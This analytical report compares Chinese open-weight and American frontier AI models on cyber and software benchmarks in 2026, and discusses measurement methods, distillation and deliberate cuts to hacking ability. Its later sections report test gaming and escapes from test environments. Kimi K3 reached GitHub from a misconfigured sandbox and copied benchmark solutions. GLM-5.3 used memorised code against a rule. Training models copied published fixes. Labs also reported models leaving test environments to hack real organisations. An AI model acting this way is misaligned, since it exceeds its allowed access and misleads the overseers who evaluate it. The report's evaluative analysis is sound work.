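Other researchers have found similar speeds. AISI calculates from the results of METR, a research non-profit, that the length of software tasks AI can complete has doubled every 4.2 months over about the same period. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the firm Lyptus Research estimates a doubling time of 5.7 months for cyber tasks since 2024. Lyptus tested its tasks with ten professional security experts.

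If the leaders' time horizon doubles every T months and a rival is L months behind, the leaders can complete tasks 2^(L/T) times as long as those the rival can complete. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, the ratio is 2^(4/4.7), or about 1.8. The table shows the ratio for the lags that AISI measured in 2026 (four to seven months) and in most of 2025 (six to ten months).

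| Doubling time | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 6-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 2.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 10.1 |

Suppose an open-weight model can reliably complete cyber tasks that take an expert one hour. If it lags the best closed model by four to seven months, and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, the closed model could complete tasks that take an expert about 1.8 to 2.8 hours. With a doubling time of three months, the same lag would mean the closed model could complete tasks of 2.5 to 5 hours.

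The upper end of each range is less certain than the lower end because it combines a seven-month lag measured on a cyber range with doubling times measured on AISI's narrow tasks. Progress on long attacks may be faster or slower than on those tasks. On the narrow tasks alone, where the lags were four and five months, a doubling time of 4.7 months gives a ratio of only 1.8 to 2.1.

The three-month doubling time is an illustration, but the true figure for 2026 may well be below 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Its tasks had also become too easy to show which. The longest would take an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even though AISI limited both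 models to 2.5 million tokens per task.

AISI's later tests suggest that progress stayed fast. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range in every completed run, while the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. AISI called this a rapid advance since April. But results on one range are not enough to calculate a doubling time, so they cannot replace the 4.7-month estimate.

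### Is the gap closing?

By AISI's figures, the number of months by which open-weight models trail the frontier in cyber has fallen by about a third since 2025. Whether the gap in capability also narrowed depends on how fast the frontier advanced. If the length of task that leading models can complete doubled every 4.7 months throughout, their advantage in task length fell from a factor of 2.4–4.4 to a factor of 1.8–2.8. If the doubling time had shortened to three months by 2026, the advantage would be 2.5–5.0, slightly more than in 2025. At a doubling time of a little over three months, the advantage would be unchanged. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 far exceeded the old trend, so it is quite possible that the lag shortened in the first half of 2026 without the capability gap narrowing.

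GLM-5.3 was far better than GLM-5.2 at building exploits, yet its lag in cyber was about the same. A constant lag means that the follower is now making the gains that the leaders made four months earlier, at about the same speed. The score gap then depends mainly on how much the leaders have improved since then. If the leaders slow down, the gap will shrink even if the followers don't speed up, because the followers will still have recent advances to reproduce.

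Whether the gap appears to have narrowed also depends on the earlier estimate used for comparison. AISI's trends report, drawing on external data, had put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months. A lag of four to seven months is little different from that estimate, though the estimate was not specific to cyber. The claim that the cyber gap has narrowed is based on AISI's internal tests from 2025, for which it has published only the range.

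### Assumptions behind the months

CAISI's formula gives each model one ability, so a model that is better overall should have a better chance on every task. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each beat the other on one of CAISI's two software tests. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds a lasting pattern in Anthropic's Claude models, which include Opus. Most generations do better at software engineering than their general index suggests. They have done worse than that index at mathematics, though Opus 4.6 and 4.7 come within a point of it.

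A Chinese model that is strong in mathematics but weak in hacking could receive the same overall ability estimate as an American model with the opposite strengths, and the resulting lag would describe neither field well. CAISI chose to estimate a single ability for each model because this method is simple and predicts results well. Its separate cyber estimate partly solves the mismatch, but it still combines puzzle-solving and browser exploits in one number. The formula also describes tasks that a model either solves or fails, while PortBench and ExploitBench award partial credit, and CAISI does not explain how it fits those scores.

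The weights are also a choice, and equal weights for five fields are hard to justify for a planner who cares mostly about cyber. Changing the list of tests can change the lag too. The lag for Chinese developers fell from eight months in spring, measured with V4 Pro, to six months in summer, measured with GLM-5.2, and some of that improvement may come from the change in tests. The spring calculation included abstract reasoning, where V4 Pro trailed by 33 points. The summer calculation left out abstract reasoning and included ExploitBench, and the July report does not state the weights used.

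Finally, CAISI and AISI count from release dates, which can differ from when developers finished their models. Suppose an American company holds a model back for two months of safety testing, while a Chinese company releases an equally capable one two weeks after finishing it. If the Chinese release comes four months after the American one, the Chinese company finished its model five and a half months after its rival. Comparing release dates would understate the American lead in building models by six weeks.

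The release date matters to someone waiting to download the weights, but the published lag describes only that day. GLM-5.2 was released in June with the same cyber ability as a model from February. If no better open-weight model had been released by August, anyone relying on downloads would have been six months behind.

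## Why are the gaps so large in cyber and software engineering?

Cyber tests and PortBench separate strong models from weaker ones more sharply than most other tests, even among American models. The gaps look smaller in mathematics partly because strong models all score near 100% on the easy tests. It is plausible, but unproven, that small differences in reliability multiply over long tasks, and that the leading companies have improved fastest where a machine can check a model's work. Some commentators suspect that Chinese models are weak at hacking because their developers copied American models that refuse to help with it, but this is conjecture. Several Chinese companies have deliberately weakened their models' hacking ability, but they announced this only in October and November 2026, too late to affect the gaps that CAISI had measured by July.

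### Ceilings

No model can score above 100%, so two strong models can get similar scores on an easy test. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gives it a 43-point lead on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, but only a nine-point lead on one that V4 Pro solves 90% of the time.

Log-odds correct for this because the difference between two models' log-odds does not shrink near the top of the scale as the score gap does. The log-odds of a score p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A difference of 1 means the leader's odds are 2.7 times as high, and a difference of 1.6 means they are about five times as high. The table shows how far three models trailed GPT-5.5 in log-odds, calculated from the scores in CAISI's V4 Pro evaluation.

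| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| PortBench | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1.5 | no score | 0.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| FrontierScience | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

V4 Pro's six-point deficit on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, becomes a difference of 1.0, more than twice its difference on SWE-bench Verified. Much of the apparent closeness on GPQA-Diamond is therefore due to scores being near the test's maximum.

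The table leaves out mathematics because the scores are too close to 100% to measure the gap reliably. On SMT 2025, GPT-5.5 scored 99% and V4 Pro 96%, but because those scores are rounded, the difference in log-odds could be anything from 0.9 to 2.2. These tests could therefore fail to show a large gap in mathematical ability. There may be one, since The Decoder (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, lags far behind them in mathematics as well as in cyber.

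Ceilings can explain the small gaps in mathematics, but not the one on FrontierScience. GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 74%, so there was room for a larger gap. If V4 Pro had trailed by as much as it did on the capture-the-flag puzzles, it would have scored about 42%. The real ceiling could be below 100% if some questions have faulty answers, but Mythos Preview later scored 83%. Even with a ceiling of 83%, the gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro would rise only to 0.9 in log-odds, which is still smaller than the gap in cyber.

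### The same pattern among American models

V4 Pro's results are close to those of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that CAISI placed near it in overall ability. Both solved 32% of the capture-the-flag puzzles (V4 Pro's figure is partly an estimate) and 74% of FrontierScience. Their scores were within three points on PortBench and within one on SWE-bench Verified. V4 Pro is therefore not unusually bad at hacking for a model of its general ability, and its weakness there can be explained without a cause specific to Chinese models.

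Opus 4.6, released two months before GPT-5.5, was also furthest behind it on the puzzles and on PortBench, and almost level with it on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the difference reflects the two companies' different strengths, but it also suggests that the leading models were improving fastest at hard cyber tasks and work on whole programs. A rival several months behind in everything will trail most on the tasks where the leaders have just improved most.

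The ranking of tests can change with the models. In CAISI's July scores, GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by 1.6 on ExploitBench, 1.7 on PortBench and 1.1 on the capture-the-flag puzzles. But the difference on SWE-bench Verified was now 1.0, nearly as large as on the puzzles, though the score gap was only 14 points. FrontierScience was still much lower, at 0.5. (ExploitBench and PortBench give partial credit, so log-odds are only a rough guide there.)

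### Long chains of steps

Attacking a network takes many steps, and one failure can end the attempt. If all n steps must succeed, and each does so independently with probability p, the whole chain succeeds with probability pⁿ. "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network, has 32 steps:

| Reliability per step | Chance of completing all 32 steps |
|---|---|
| 99% | 72% |
| 95% | 19% |
| 90% | 3% |

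These three levels of reliability would differ by at most nine points on a test of single steps, but by as much as 69 points on a test of the full chain.

The Kimi K3 results allow a rough check. If each step succeeds with probability p and an attempt ends at the first failure, the average number of completed steps is p + p² + … + p³². Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps in UK AISI and CAISI's test, which implies a reliability of about 96% per step. The leading American models averaged 28.5, which implies about 99.3%. At those rates, Kimi K3 should finish about one attempt in four and the American models about four in five. Kimi K3 actually finished one in ten, and the best closed models in earlier tests finished six and seven in ten. These results are a little worse than the formula predicts, but ten attempts are too few to rule the formula out.

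The formula assumes that a failed step is final, but often it isn't. Suppose a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, but detects every failure and can try once more. If the second try is independent of the first, its reliability per step rises to 99%, and its chance of finishing the range rises from 3% to 72%. With a third try, that chance would be 97%. On this range, retries only use more tokens, because no defender reacts to failed attempts. The difference between two models may then depend mostly on whether they detect their mistakes and change their approach.

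Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives some evidence of this. In the security company's tests, Kimi K3 kept track of an attack across several systems and recovered from approaches that had failed. GLM-5.2 often finished exploring the target or completed an early stage of the attack, but solved none of the challenges in the same suite. But on Irregular's harder FrontierCyber set, Kimi K3 also fell short, making progress without any verified solves.

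The formula also assumes that all steps are equally hard. GLM-5.2's stall after step 11 looks more like one missing skill than a small, steady risk of error. If so, more attempts would help little. An average doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model that always stops at step 11 can have the same average as one that fails at many different steps.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) lists errors particular to long software tasks, such as losing track of an earlier decision, declaring a half-finished repair complete and drifting from the original goal. These errors could lower a model's score more on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified, where the repairs are smaller.

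But a task's length alone does not produce a large gap. SWE-bench Verified also requires many actions. In a set-up that *CoT-Proxy* (Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano, 2026) used for its experiments, one OpenAI model averaged 17 responses per task and a Chinese model averaged 44. Yet V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by only 0.4 in log-odds on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 1.5 on ARC-AGI-2, whose visual puzzles have no network to cross or program to build. Long chains of actions are a plausible reason for the wide gaps on cyber ranges, but something else must contribute to the other wide gaps.

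### Published and unpublished tasks

In software engineering, V4 Pro did far better on SWE-bench Verified, whose fixes are public, than on the held-out PortBench. One possible reason is that it had seen some of those fixes in training.

Training can also reward a model for looking up answers. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the Chinese company Xiaomi's report on a family of open-weight models, describes models doing this when given real bugs to repair. Asked to fix a fault in the testing tool pytest, for example, a model installed a newer version of pytest, read the corrected code and passed the automatic checks without working out the repair. Xiaomi then cut off network access, deleted later versions from each project's history and had another agent search for remaining leaks. In the final training run, confirmed cases stayed below 2% of attempts. A less careful developer could end up with a model that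 is good at finding published fixes, a skill that would be no use on PortBench.

However, GPT-5.4 mini had almost the same pair of scores as V4 Pro, so the contrast is not unique to Chinese models. Besides being private, PortBench requires much more code than SWE-bench Verified. Separating the effects of secrecy and the amount of code would require private tasks built just like those in SWE-bench Verified.

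Test secrecy explains even less of the gap in cyber. ExploitBench is public, and CTF-Archive-Diamond draws its puzzles from an existing university platform, yet the gaps on both are large. If Chinese models had memorized the answers to these tests, they would have done better. Exposure to published answers therefore cannot be the reason they trail in hacking, though it may inflate their scores on SWE-bench Verified.

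### Training on tasks that a machine can check

The frontier may have moved fastest in coding and cyber because these fields suit reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. A program can test a proposed repair within minutes, thousands of times over, without a person reading the code. Mathematics answers are also easy to check, and the leading models score close to the maximum on CAISI's mathematics tests. FrontierScience includes open-ended research problems that are harder to mark automatically, and all four models in CAISI's comparison scored between 72% and 79% on it. These results fit the explanation, but four models and a handful of tests cannot establish it.

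*MiMo-V2.6* shows how the training works. At each step, Xiaomi's model makes 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 attempts in total. The system compares each attempt's reward with the average for its task. If four of the 16 succeed, the average reward is 0.25, so each success receives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training then makes the behaviour in successful attempts more likely and that in failures less likely. Xiaomi also adjusts for the quality and length of the work.

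Xiaomi discards tasks on which all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, since there are no successes and failures to compare. This may help whoever is already ahead, because a model that solves a difficult exploit task once in 16 attempts can learn from that success, while a weaker model that never solves it can't learn from that task.

Coding made up 68% of the tasks in Xiaomi's run and cyber 4%. In the cyber tasks, the model received a program and a description of a known flaw, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. Complex programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the checker accepted an input only if it caused the right type of error in the right place. OSS-Fuzz, a service that searches open-source software for faults, supplied tens of thousands of confirmed flaws to practise on. Triggering a flaw is only the first step in an exploit, but tasks like these give developers a large,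 cheap supply of security exercises.

Performance rose steadily as Xiaomi spent more on training. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, the larger model improved from 58.4% to 72.6% (a gain of 0.6 in log-odds) over a run that cost $2.6 million. A smaller model improved from 48.7% to 65.7% (0.7 in log-odds) for $0.9 million. In a separate experiment, the model's average score with three agent programs it had not trained with rose from about 50% to 66%. These are the company's own results, but they show that practice can produce large gains at a modest price.

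More computing power helps only if the tasks are good. Xiaomi found that automatic checks sometimes rejected correct repairs or accepted bad ones, so it had an agent attempt each task four times and another agent audit the results. It also ran the checks eight times to find any that gave inconsistent answers. Building thousands of reliable practice environments takes skill and money, so a company with better ones could keep that advantage for some time.

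GLM-5.3 is the clearest evidence that training after the base model can greatly improve a model's hacking ability, because Z.ai says it has the same base model as GLM-5.2. In the Japanese institute's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 1.4 log-odds higher than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, almost as large as the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview in July. It is unclear from Z.ai's account how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

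Researchers disagree about what this training adds. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) found that rewarding only the final result of a long task gives limited gains in the share of tasks that a model can solve at least once in several attempts. On that view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. That could still matter a great deal, because small gains in reliability at each step compound over a long task. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (2026) found that training a small model to reason over long documents also raised its scores on two sets of long web-search tasks, by 4.8 and 7.0 points. The experiment was preliminary and included no hacking tasks.

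Customer demand for coding agents gives developers a reason to concentrate on these skills. Xiaomi turned its employees' requests for software work into training tasks. Tencent says it built a preview of its Hy4 model with data from in-house experts in fields such as software engineering and security, and designed it together with its commercial products. Demand and checkable tasks can explain why coding and hacking advance quickly, but not why American companies are ahead, since Xiaomi and Tencent are both Chinese. Better access to chips is a plausible cause of the lead because it may let American companies run more of this training, though Xiaomi's results cannot confirm that.

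### Distillation

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another. A developer can distill a closed model by sending it many tasks, recording what it does and training its own model to do the same. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot AI of using the outputs of Anthropic's Fable in this way to improve Kimi K3. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, many observers believe that distillation explains much of China's recent progress, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny it.

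A recorded answer to a short question gives a student model most of what it needs to answer that question, but a recorded attack covers only the situations the teacher model encountered. If the student makes a mistake the teacher never made, it has no example to follow. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) makes this argument about agents that try to take full control of a Linux computer. It therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises from the situations its own actions create and is rewarded mainly for confirmed control of the machine.

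Kopiczko and colleagues measured how much skill at long tasks a student model can acquire from a closed teacher model. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved 88.2% of SWE-bench Verified. They ran it eight times on each of 500 repair tasks from projects outside that benchmark and kept the 2,970 successful attempts. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning to prevent distillation and returns at most a summary, so the researchers trained students on the teacher's actions, with or without those summaries. The table gives the students' percentage scores on SWE-bench Verified.

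| Student | Before training | Actions only | Actions and summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | 18.0 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 27.8 | 35.2 |

Distillation clearly still works when the reasoning is hidden, but even the larger student closed only a little over a third of the gap to its teacher. On AppWorld, where agents operate everyday applications, the same student went from completing 11.5% of single tasks to 59.1%, closing about 60% of the gap to the teacher's 89.3%. On a stricter measure, which counts a group of related tasks only if every task in it succeeds, the student reached 33.9% and the teacher 82.1%, and the student closed under 40% of the gap. The student had learned many of the right actions but was less consistent than the teacher.

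The experiment cannot show whether skills for long tasks transfer less well than short answers, because the students were already good at short problems. Before any distillation, Qwen3-4B solved 74.7% of a set of competition mathematics problems but only 2.7% of SWE-bench Verified. The students were also far smaller than Kimi K3, and a larger one might learn more. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) claims much greater success, with a 35-billion-parameter agent that matches trillion-parameter models on long tasks. However, the agent's developers had trained the specialist teachers themselves and could use them to correct the student's own attempts, while a company that copies a closed model has only what the service returns.

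The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 is weak in cyber because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with attacks, so a training set built from its models' responses would contain little on exploits. CAISI and AISI tested the American models with such filters off. On this account, a Chinese developer could have copied general coding skill but not the hacking skill that the tests revealed.

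Missing cyber data is a reasonable explanation, but several results count against it as a general one. V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 trailed by about as much on PortBench as in cyber, even though filters against hacking would not stop anyone from learning to rewrite a harmless command-line tool. GPT-5.4 mini has nearly the same weaknesses as V4 Pro, although its developer owns the stronger model and doesn't need to get past filters. GLM-5.3 also made its large gain on ExploitBench while the American companies were restricting their most capable models. Missing cyber data could still have held back Kimi K3 in particular, but nobody outside Moonshot can check without the company's training records.

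A better test of how much distillation matters may be under way. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and cites an estimate that Chinese models' lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. If the lag does grow, distillation will look more important. But Chinese companies have also been losing access to rented chips, so either change could explain a longer lag.

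### Deliberate reduction

Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and said it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company had found that security material and exercises in finding software flaws had ended up in the training text and reinforcement-learning tasks. It removed them from both and kept the general coding material.

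The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the restricted model, K3.1 Pro, scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The restricted model failed twice as often, and the difference in log-odds is 0.8, about half of V4 Pro's deficit on the capture-the-flag puzzles. It still did better than its predecessor, which suggests that much of a model's hacking ability comes with general coding skill, though no outsider has verified the scores.

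Tencent released Hy4 on November 4. Sunil and Baptista, in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, report that the company trained it to identify and fix software flaws but excluded training material on building hacking tools and breaking into systems. Tencent's own specialists found no sign of increased risk. Alibaba followed on November 16 with Qwen4-Max. ABC Color's *Alibaba presenta su nuevo modelo de IA, Qwen4-Max* (2026) reports that Alibaba likewise kept training data on finding and repairing flaws and removed data on attacks. Alibaba kept the model closed, and its safety results come from internal tests that nobody has independently verified, according to La Opinión's *Alibaba presenta Qwen4-Max, un modelo de IA con nuevas barreras de seguridad*.

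The journalists Ding and Anderson connect these releases with a Chinese government proposal in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. Moonshot announced its restrictions only about a week later, and it had almost certainly filtered the training data before the proposal. The proposal therefore cannot be the whole reason for the restrictions, unless the company knew of it in advance.

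Not every Chinese developer made the same choice. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes as a temporary guardrail. GLM-5.3 could therefore show a cyber improvement that a filtered model from an equally skilled company would not.

The cuts to cyber data came too late to explain the gaps measured for V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, but they will make later comparisons harder. If an evaluator had tested only the released K3.1 Pro, part of its gap with the American models would have come from Moonshot's decision to remove cyber data, since the company had already built a version that scored 9.5 points higher.

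## How far can these measurements be trusted?

The official tests are good evidence that the best American models were ahead in cyber when the governments tested them, but the estimates of that lead could easily be off by a few months. In autumn 2026 several companies published tests in which Chinese open-weight models came close to American models or beat them. Much of the disagreement comes from which tasks and which American models the testers chose. The rest comes from errors, some of which make the lead look larger and others smaller, and nobody has measured them well enough to estimate their combined effect.

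### Tests that found a small gap or none

Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410 (14%), a difference that chance could easily produce. On Anthropic's private test of binary exploitation (attacks on compiled programs), GLM-5.3 fully hijacked the program in 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did. Anthropic used these results to argue that governments should test capable models independently, including GLM-5.3's successors. A finding that a free rival has caught up with Mythos Preview supports that argument, but it could also hurt Anthropic's sales, because Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's.

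Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, built two simulated company networks. In the first, a model had to break in through a public website. In the second, harder one, it had to compromise one company to reach another's systems. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, which draws on a report in WIRED, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, a model open only to approved users, met about 81% of the objectives overall, and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%. The gap was larger in the harder scenario, where the OpenAI model met 27 of the 31 objectives (87%) and DeepSeek met 21 (68%). If Vals gave the two scenarios equal weight, DeepSeek must have been slightly ahead in the first one. Vals has no model of its own to promote, though a surprising result does bring an evaluation company attention.

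The best result for the Chinese models came from A Security, an Israeli AI cybersecurity firm, on November 23. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the firm generated web applications with planted flaws and realistic defences, such as firewalls and limits on how fast a visitor can send requests. Each model investigated the same 100 clues to possible flaws three times. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash each found 86% per run, and the other four commercial models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did no better. Each set of applications contained 14 flaws, so DeepSeek's lead was 13 flaws to 12.

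A Security's comparison included no Anthropic model. It included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is far weaker than the newer GPT-6 Astra on AISI's hardest cyber range. A Security also ran the models inside its own four-agent exploitation system, and good results from a cheap model help advertise that system.

### Longer attacks and newer rivals

The security company Irregular got a weaker result for GLM-5.3 in October. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 attack scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The scenarios require a model to choose a route, coordinate dependent steps and recover from failures. Some also include simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive, or meeting recordings that contain a password (Irregular, *CyScenarioBench*).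 GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios for Irregular, but they were from a different set, so the two scores cannot be used to measure the gap between the models.

These measurements do allow a rough estimate of the lag. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, so it may be as much as eight months behind them on attacks of this length. Irregular also has an interest in the results, because it is an evaluation partner of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment*.

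Anthropic's result is compatible with CAISI's estimate that GLM-5.3 was four months behind, because Mythos Preview dates from April. By August Anthropic had a stronger model, Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own ExploitBench scores of 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5, so GLM-5.3 could match Mythos Preview, the leading model in April, and still trail Mythos 5, the summer's leading model, by almost 24 points. Anthropic said its findings broadly matched CAISI's.

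Task length explains much of the remaining difference between results. A Security tested models on individual flaws, while Irregular tested them on whole attacks. Vals found the clearest gap in the scenario that crossed from one network into another. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found that GLM-5.2, too, was strongest on the short technical tasks, and AISI measured a longer lag for it on a cyber range than on narrow tasks. None of these comparisons is conclusive by itself, but they all suggest that open-weight models fall further behind as attacks get longer.

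The gap can disappear on a broad index. Willison (2026) notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on many kinds of task, gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points, compared with 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Moonshot had deliberately reduced this model's hacking ability, so its rank is a poor measure of the cyber lead.

### Supporting software

Security companies usually surround a model with software that divides up the work and checks the results. The effect is visible on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can write an input that triggers a known flaw. Tencent (2026) and the Chinese security company NSFOCUS both ran Z.ai's models in their own systems, while Z.ai used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. The companies reported all the scores themselves.

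| Model | Supporting software | CyberGym score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 68.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | Tencent's system | 84.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | NSFOCUS's system | 93.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code | 84.5 |
| GLM-5.3 | NSFOCUS's system | 95.0 |

Tencent's system raised GLM-5.1 to about the level that GLM-5.3 reached with Claude Code. It multiplied the model's odds of success by 2.4, which would equal a gain of about 150 points on CAISI's scale. The American frontier recently took two to three months to gain that much. The conversion to points is rough because CAISI's scale is based on other tests, but it suggests that supporting software can make about as much difference as the gap between some estimates of the lag.

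NSFOCUS's results show how a good system can also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 scored only 1.4 points apart on CyberGym in that system, although GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's ExploitBench score in the Japanese institute's test. A ceiling on CyberGym scores explains only part of this, because the difference is also small in log-odds (0.3, compared with 1.4 on ExploitBench). CyberGym requires only an input that triggers the flaw, and the system may supply much of the skill that the weaker model lacks. The same could be true of A Security's four agents.

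The American models would presumably benefit from such systems too. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that Aisle, a company that sells AI security, claimed in June that its agents already outperformed Mythos in several tests. A fair comparison would tune the software for each model separately, but this is expensive, and no public test has done it thoroughly. An unsuitable set-up can ruin a model's results, as the Japanese institute's first attempt with GLM-5.3 showed.

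### Budgets and repeated attempts

Any limit on computing cuts off attacks that a model might have finished. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two cyber ranges and found that each tenfold increase in tokens added about the same amount of progress, with no plateau. The 100-million-token limit on "The Last Ones" is therefore a convention, and a model's score there is not its maximum.

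Equal token limits also favour expensive models if the real constraint is money. In Vals's test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol, so one attempt with the American model cost as much as about six to 23 with the Chinese one. Repeated attempts help, too. In A Security's test, GLM-5.3 missed some flaws in a typical run, but it was the only model to find every flaw at least once over three runs.

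A team could also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on ten hacking scenarios in April. The model was weaker than GLM-5.1 but approached the scenarios differently, so the two together were more capable than either alone. Official scores measure one model at a time, so they don't capture this gain.

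### Safeguards and unreleased models

CAISI and UK AISI switch off American models' safeguards for testing. This is the right way to measure what developers can build, but it exaggerates the American lead in what the public can obtain, because the public versions keep those safeguards. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can also remove its refusal training. CAISI's comparison for GLM-5.3 exaggerates the lead in public access further because it included American models that only vetted users could reach.

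Leaving safeguards on creates the opposite error. Access rules can also change after a test. Max Justicz, a startup executive, used GPT-5.6 Sol through an OpenAI programme for defenders to find a severe flaw affecting Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz thinks OpenAI has since weakened the version available in that programme. If he is right, an old score for that service would overstate what its users can do today.

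Neither country's public models are the most capable its developers have. On November 5 OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber, available only to selected customers, so the restricted model that Vals tested was no longer the company's most specialized one. Alex Zenla, co-founder of the security company Edera, warned that American laboratories may have stronger systems that they have not released. In China, Moonshot had built a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that was better at hacking than the one it released. Outsiders cannot tell which country's developers are holding back more.

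### Answers from memory and from outside the test

Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had deliberately introduced into open-source code. In about 80% of the successful runs reviewed, code that the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to the result. A model that remembers the original code can compare it with the altered copy and notice what changed. In some runs this memory gave an early clue, but in others it only supported a finding the model had already made, so some of these successes are still evidence of the model's ability to find flaws.

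Using remembered code broke no rule in that test. In separate tests, Irregular prohibited reproducing code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so. Cutting off the internet cannot prevent this, because the knowledge is already in the model. Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too. If the models being compared do this equally, much of the error cancels out, but the developer of a rival model released later has had more time to train it on published answers. The developer may also have trained it for the kind of test in question. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks specifically to make it better at finding flaws.

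In August, Kimi K3 got answers from outside its test environment instead of solving the problems. Frontier Security, a cybersecurity company, was evaluating the model with AISI's free software. Several headlines associated the test with AISI, but Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Frontier ran it independently. A misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to The Next Web (2026). Kimi K3 inspected its network settings and found that it could reach GitHub. Forkast reports that it then copied the benchmark's files and read the solutions.

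The Kimi K3 incident required no exploit, so it doesn't support the conclusion of Frontier's chief executive, Yaron Singer, that the lack of guardrails makes it "a very good hacking model". It shows that the model would cheat when it could, and an evaluator who had looked only at the answers would have overestimated its skill. The problem isn't confined to Chinese models, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had reported that their models left test environments and went on to hack real organisations. The researchers warned that other models with the same access would probably take the shortcut, as The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* reports.

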